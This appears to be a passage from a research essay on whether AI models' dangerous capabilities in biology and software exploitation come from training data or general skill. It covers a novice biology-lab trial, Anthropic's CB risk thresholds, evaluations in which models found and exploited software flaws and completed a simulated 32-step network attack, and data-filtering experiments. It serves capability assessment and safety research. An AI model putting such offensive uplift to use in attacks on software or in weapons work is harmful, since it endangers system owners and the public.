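The most direct evidence on whether this knowledge helps people comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All of them could use the internet, but 76 had no access to language models. The other 77 could also use the leading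 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biology.

Participants had five tasks, starting with accurate pipetting and ending with measuring RNA. The middle three, which the researchers called the core sequence, were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease. Together, these three stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no protocols, had to find the right materials in a long inventory, and could try as often as they liked.

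| Result | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among those who attended regularly | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The groups differed by one person on the main result. For cell culture, the difference fell just short of statistical significance among all participants but was significant among those who attended regularly. Participants with models also finished this task about six days sooner. When the researchers split the four main tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

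Because so few people finished the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 (a moderate reduction) to 2.62 (more than a doubling). They put the probability of a positive effect at about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

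Models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, which is a standard procedure. But assembling DNA required them to analyse particular sequences and choose matching materials, and they often got these steps wrong. Participants with access to models requested their first materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone work conveys things such as sterile technique better than text does, which fits Collins' observation that builders needed to see a working laser. But the trial is also evidence against the stronger versions of the tacit-knowledge thesis. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard without a mentor, yet more than half of the internet-only group succeeded. That group had videos, equipment and unlimited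 attempts, so they got demonstration and feedback without meeting an expert.

### Why neither result settles the matter for later models

The results of the virology test and the trial seem to conflict, since o3 beat most experts on the test and was one of the models novices used in the trial. One explanation is that experts wrote the test's questions, and they know what information matters and use the right terms. A novice may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. In the trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, and those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

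The trial was also too small for how hard the tasks turned out to be. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. With the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence only about 36% of the time, and a tripling about three quarters of the time. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't rule out a large effect.

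The newest models in the trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both released in August 2025, and participants could use them only in the last weeks. By autumn 2026 they were more than a year old. This delay is normal for trials. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the median randomised trial in medicine tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with 3 months for the median preprint (a paper released before peer review). Better models or specialised tools can fix faults of the kind that held some participants back, such as wrong DNA sequences. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

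The results can't be confidently projected upwards either. A model that scores 90% on written troubleshooting doesn't improve a beginner's manual skill, and the trial didn't measure how much of the remaining difficulty was manual. Participants also didn't have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials or combine the tasks, as they would in a real project. A language model might help with some of that work.

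### Known weapons and novel ones

Companies have to decide on safeguards without waiting for better trials. Anthropic divides chemical and biological risk by whether the weapon already exists. Its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the lower level, CB-1, as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in that model.

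Helping with a known weapon is mostly a matter of retrieval, whereas a novel one mostly requires reconstruction. Somebody has already chosen a route to the known weapon and found conditions that work. Whatever they published may be in the training data, and a model can help by finding and explaining it. No such record exists for a novel weapon, so a model would have to reason from general science and would still need experiments to answer the questions that science can't.

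The match is only rough. The makers of known weapons kept many details secret, as the Canadian laser builders did, and a model would have to reconstruct those details or do without. A novel design might differ from a known one in only one respect and need very little reconstruction. Anthropic's definitions also depend on whom the model could help or replace, which is a matter of skill as much as information.

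According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the higher threshold, CB-2, used to cover AI that could "significantly help" with novel weapons and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic has said that its models may give relevant attackers significant uplift without meeting the new threshold. A model found to be below CB-2 could therefore still be useful to a team that already has experts.

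Judging substitution is difficult because it means comparing a model with people who are rare by definition. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that the determination relied partly on automated tests and heavily on evaluations run by people. The newest automated test for CB-2 the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026 and involved designing RNA sequences.

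The distinction between known and novel weapons also matters for filtering training data, because a developer can try to remove the published records of a known weapon, but there are no such records to remove for a novel one.

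## Software exploitation

Software exploitation involves finding a flaw in a program and using it to make the program do something its owner did not intend, such as revealing private data. Epoch AI, in a review of the public evidence on Anthropic's Mythos models, treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate abilities. Both require facts as well as skill, as chemistry does, but here a model can get far more of the facts while it works.

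### Why finding flaws is mostly a skill

Suppose a calendar program treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. Century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, so the program is wrong about 1900 and 2100. A model can find this bug without having read about the program. It can read the code, notice that the rule lacks the century exception, enter 29 February 1900 and see whether the program accepts it.

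In the earlier notation, the program's code is part of the prompt, P, and the rule about century years is in the training data, D. If F is whether the program handles 1900 correctly, then

H(F | D, P) = 0,

so an ideal reader has nothing left to look up. The difficulty is knowing where to look. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and trying a billion pairs a second would take about 585 years. A good programmer reads the code and picks the few inputs most likely to break it. Programmers practise this whenever they debug, so a model can learn much of it from text and tasks that have nothing to do with security.

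Running the program also gives feedback within seconds and at almost no cost, whereas a chemist may wait a day to learn that a reaction failed. The feedback can be detailed too. Like the checker that marked the six-digit code one digit at a time, an error message that identifies the faulty line narrows the search much faster than just "wrong" would.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes tests at Anthropic that relied on both advantages. Anthropic released the model to a limited group of organisations in April 2026. The researchers put a program and its source code on a machine with no internet access and asked the model to find a security flaw. The model typically read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and repeated the process.

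The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The researchers mostly looked for a kind of flaw that a standard tool can confirm automatically, which made so many attempts practical. They had earlier reported 112 flaws found by Claude Opus 4.6 to the makers of the Firefox browser, and all were real.

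### Facts that a model has to observe

Some facts can't be worked out from code. A random password of 12 letters and digits has about 71 bits of entropy (12 × log₂ 62), which programming skill does not reduce. Unpublished details of a company's systems, such as how it connects its internal machines, are also largely arbitrary.

Other facts concern a single installation. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) discusses publicly known flaws that remain on some devices because nobody has updated them. A model's training data may cover such a flaw thoroughly but can't show whether a particular machine has had the update.

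Data filtering offers no protection, since these facts were never in the training data. A model with access to the system may be able to observe many of them. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could study some programs even without their source code, using only the finished product. The model is most likely to lack facts that the system doesn't reveal, such as a well-kept password, though a flaw elsewhere may make the password unnecessary.

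Programming also depends on many arbitrary public facts, such as function names and file format layouts. A filter aimed at security text would leave most of these in the training data, because ordinary programmers need them too.

### What Anthropic said about Mythos Preview

Anthropic's explanation of the origin of the model's abilities supports the idea that they are mostly skill. Carlini and colleagues write that they "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities" and call them "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". They add that the same improvements made the model better at both fixing flaws and exploiting them.

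The word "explicitly" limits the statement to what Anthropic was trying to teach the model. The training data could still have contained security text, and some of the coding tasks could still have involved security flaws. The newsletter *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* restated this as the considerably stronger claim that Anthropic hadn't trained the model on security-related tasks at all.

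In the model's system card, Anthropic reported large gains on many other tests, as one would expect if the improvement was general. But the company hasn't published the training data, so outsiders can't check how much security practice the model had.

The explanation also doesn't fully account for the jump from the previous model. A month earlier, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In several hundred attempts to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times. If fixing and exploiting flaws draw on the same abilities, it is odd that Opus 4.6 was good at fixing them but almost always failed to exploit them.

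One possible answer is that exploiting a flaw takes more steps, and a modest gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase the chance of completing them all.

### A simulated network with 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on a chain of this kind. It built a simulated company network in which an attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

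AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

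Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one between 3 and 6 would still appear about a quarter of the time. Other evidence suggests that the newer version was better, though. It finished a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished that one before.

The earlier formula for long calculations applies here too. If a model succeeds at each of 32 steps independently with probability p, and one failure ends the attempt, it finishes with probability p³². Finishing 30% of attempts requires p to be about 96.3%, and finishing 60% requires about 98.4%. So the model could double its completion rate by improving about two percentage points at each step. In real attempts, some steps are harder than others and a model can often retry, but the calculation shows how a general improvement could look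 like a sudden new ability.

The test measures whether a model can plan and carry out a long attack on a small, weakly protected network after somebody has given it access. The network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

The models did not need to know the network's details in advance, because exploring it was part of the task. They could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at that limit. Recalling a fact takes very few tokens, so this suggests much of the work was searching and trying things.

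AISI also compared progress in security with that in software engineering, which it calls a related but broader set of skills. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of security tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, using data from the research organisation METR. The similar rates fit Anthropic's explanation, but they would also be similar if companies had been adding training tasks of both kinds. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the security trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether this was the start of a faster trend.

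### How much of this could be practice

None of these results shows that a model can learn to exploit software without relevant data. Public text contains a lot of security material, including descriptions of past flaws, advice on avoiding them and records of how programmers fixed them.

*RedSage* (2026) trained a classifier to pick security text out of FineWeb, a dataset of about 15 trillion tokens, for use in training a model. After cleaning, the collection had about 13 million documents and 11.7 billion tokens, though some of this may be general text. That is less than 0.1% of FineWeb, but more than a hundred times the roughly 100 million tokens of exposure that were enough for a skill to carry over in Zhang and colleagues' experiment with word problems.

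Like the software repair records used to train talkie, coding tasks can require a model to read unfamiliar code, run it, work out why it fails and try again. A model that has done this thousands of times has practised much of what it needs to find a security flaw, even if its developer never mentioned security.

There is good evidence that models aren't simply recalling the answers. Nobody had reported the flaws that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD and other software, so its training data could not have described them. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) also tested models on 12 flaws in financial programs called smart contracts, all reported after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 in simulation.

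In another test described by Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview exploited an old flaw using what seemed to be a new approach, which was more reliable than any publicly known method. Seunghyun Lee, one of the test's creators, said he had privately discussed the same approach with another expert and that they had dismissed it as too complex.

In these cases the models could not have retrieved the particular flaw (or, in Lee's example, a published solution), but they may have practiced on similar flaws, just as a new proof can use methods from thousands of old ones.

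*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) argues that the public record is less useful than it looks, because published accounts usually describe the successful attack and omit the search that led to it. The paper puts the ratio of failures to successes at 49 to 1, and argues that models need examples of failures to distinguish promising leads from useless ones. Confidentiality agreements, competition and the norms of responsible disclosure keep much of this material private. The researchers train specialised security models on generated data, so they have an interest in showing that general models lack something, but Collins found a similar gap in the laser papers.

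If this is right, models that search well probably learned to do so from something other than published accounts of attacks. A model that can run programs produces many failures of its own, and reinforcement learning can use them. Researchers still disagree about whether this teaches new methods or mainly makes existing ones more reliable, as they do for mathematics. In either case, the model may not need any text about security to get practice.

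### The experiment that would decide the question

Researchers don't seem to have published an experiment testing whether a model trained without security text can find flaws in software. The closest work is probably *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained models with 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of web text, code and general scientific papers. They also used four specialized datasets of 40 million tokens each, one of which consisted of papers on security, cryptography, networking and operating systems. Each filtered model was trained on at most one of these four datasets.

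Their measure was a compute ratio, roughly the inverse of Rathi and Radford's slowdown. A model that scores 0.5 predicts a text only as well as the unfiltered model did halfway through its training. On the general text, the filtered models scored 0.99, so they had lost almost nothing. In further experiments with models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, larger filtered models fell further behind on the removed subjects but not on the rest.

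Incomplete filtering worked much less well. When the researchers labelled only half of the data, the filter missed many papers it should have removed, and the compute ratio on the special subjects was 0.85. A method related to selective gradient masking, which gives each subject a removable part of the network, lowered the ratio to 0.60 with the same labels. This matters for security because relevant text is scattered through bug reports, news articles and code comments, where a filter can easily miss it.

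Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted text, and never asked one to find a software flaw. Their main results average over several subjects. They labelled data by source, so security pages in the general web text probably stayed in the training data, as did 2.4 billion tokens of code. A model that predicts security papers badly because it doesn't know their vocabulary might still be able to spot a bug.

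Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, mention cyber misuse as a reason for their work but tested medicine, where facts matter more. They filtered medical documents out of the training data and, at regular intervals, trained the model to predict some of those documents worse. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, undoing this took 20 times as much fine-tuning text as undoing filtering alone, but still only about 2 million tokens. It isn't clear that the same method would suppress a skill that the model keeps learning from ordinary code.

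Moonshot compared two versions of Kimi on their ability to exploit software flaws, but the company may have left security text in the pretraining data.

A better experiment would follow the design that O'Brien and colleagues used for biology and train two models of the same size on the same amount of data. One would train on everything, while the other would have all security text, including stray passages in other documents, replaced with ordinary programming text. Both would then get the same reinforcement learning on coding tasks screened for security flaws. A second pair could train on unscreened tasks to show how much practice with security flaws adds.

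The researchers would test every model on security facts, ordinary bugs, and security flaws they had placed in newly written programs. The models would be able to read and run the code. The filtered model's results could be interpreted as follows.

| Filtered model compared with its twin | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Knows fewer security facts but finds as many flaws | The skill carries over from ordinary programming |
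| Fixes ordinary bugs equally well but finds fewer flaws | Finding flaws also depends on security text |
| Does worse at both | The filter removed programming practice as well |

In the second case, the researchers could repeat the test with a short security guide in the prompt. If the guide closed the gap, the filtered model had lacked only concepts that a user could easily supply. If the gap remained, the model probably lacked practice.

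The filter would be hard to design. Many security flaws are ordinary bugs with worse consequences, and a programmer who fixes a crash may not know or say that the bug was also a security problem. A filter broad enough to catch every such fix would also remove many examples of ordinary debugging. Roland and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily.

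The models would also have to be good enough to find some flaws, or the comparison would show nothing. Training two models large enough to do that is expensive. ricdomolm's version of talkie would be a cheaper place to start, because researchers would have to screen only its repair records for security flaws. But it fixed so few ordinary bugs that if it failed to find security flaws, the most likely reason would be that it can't program well enough.
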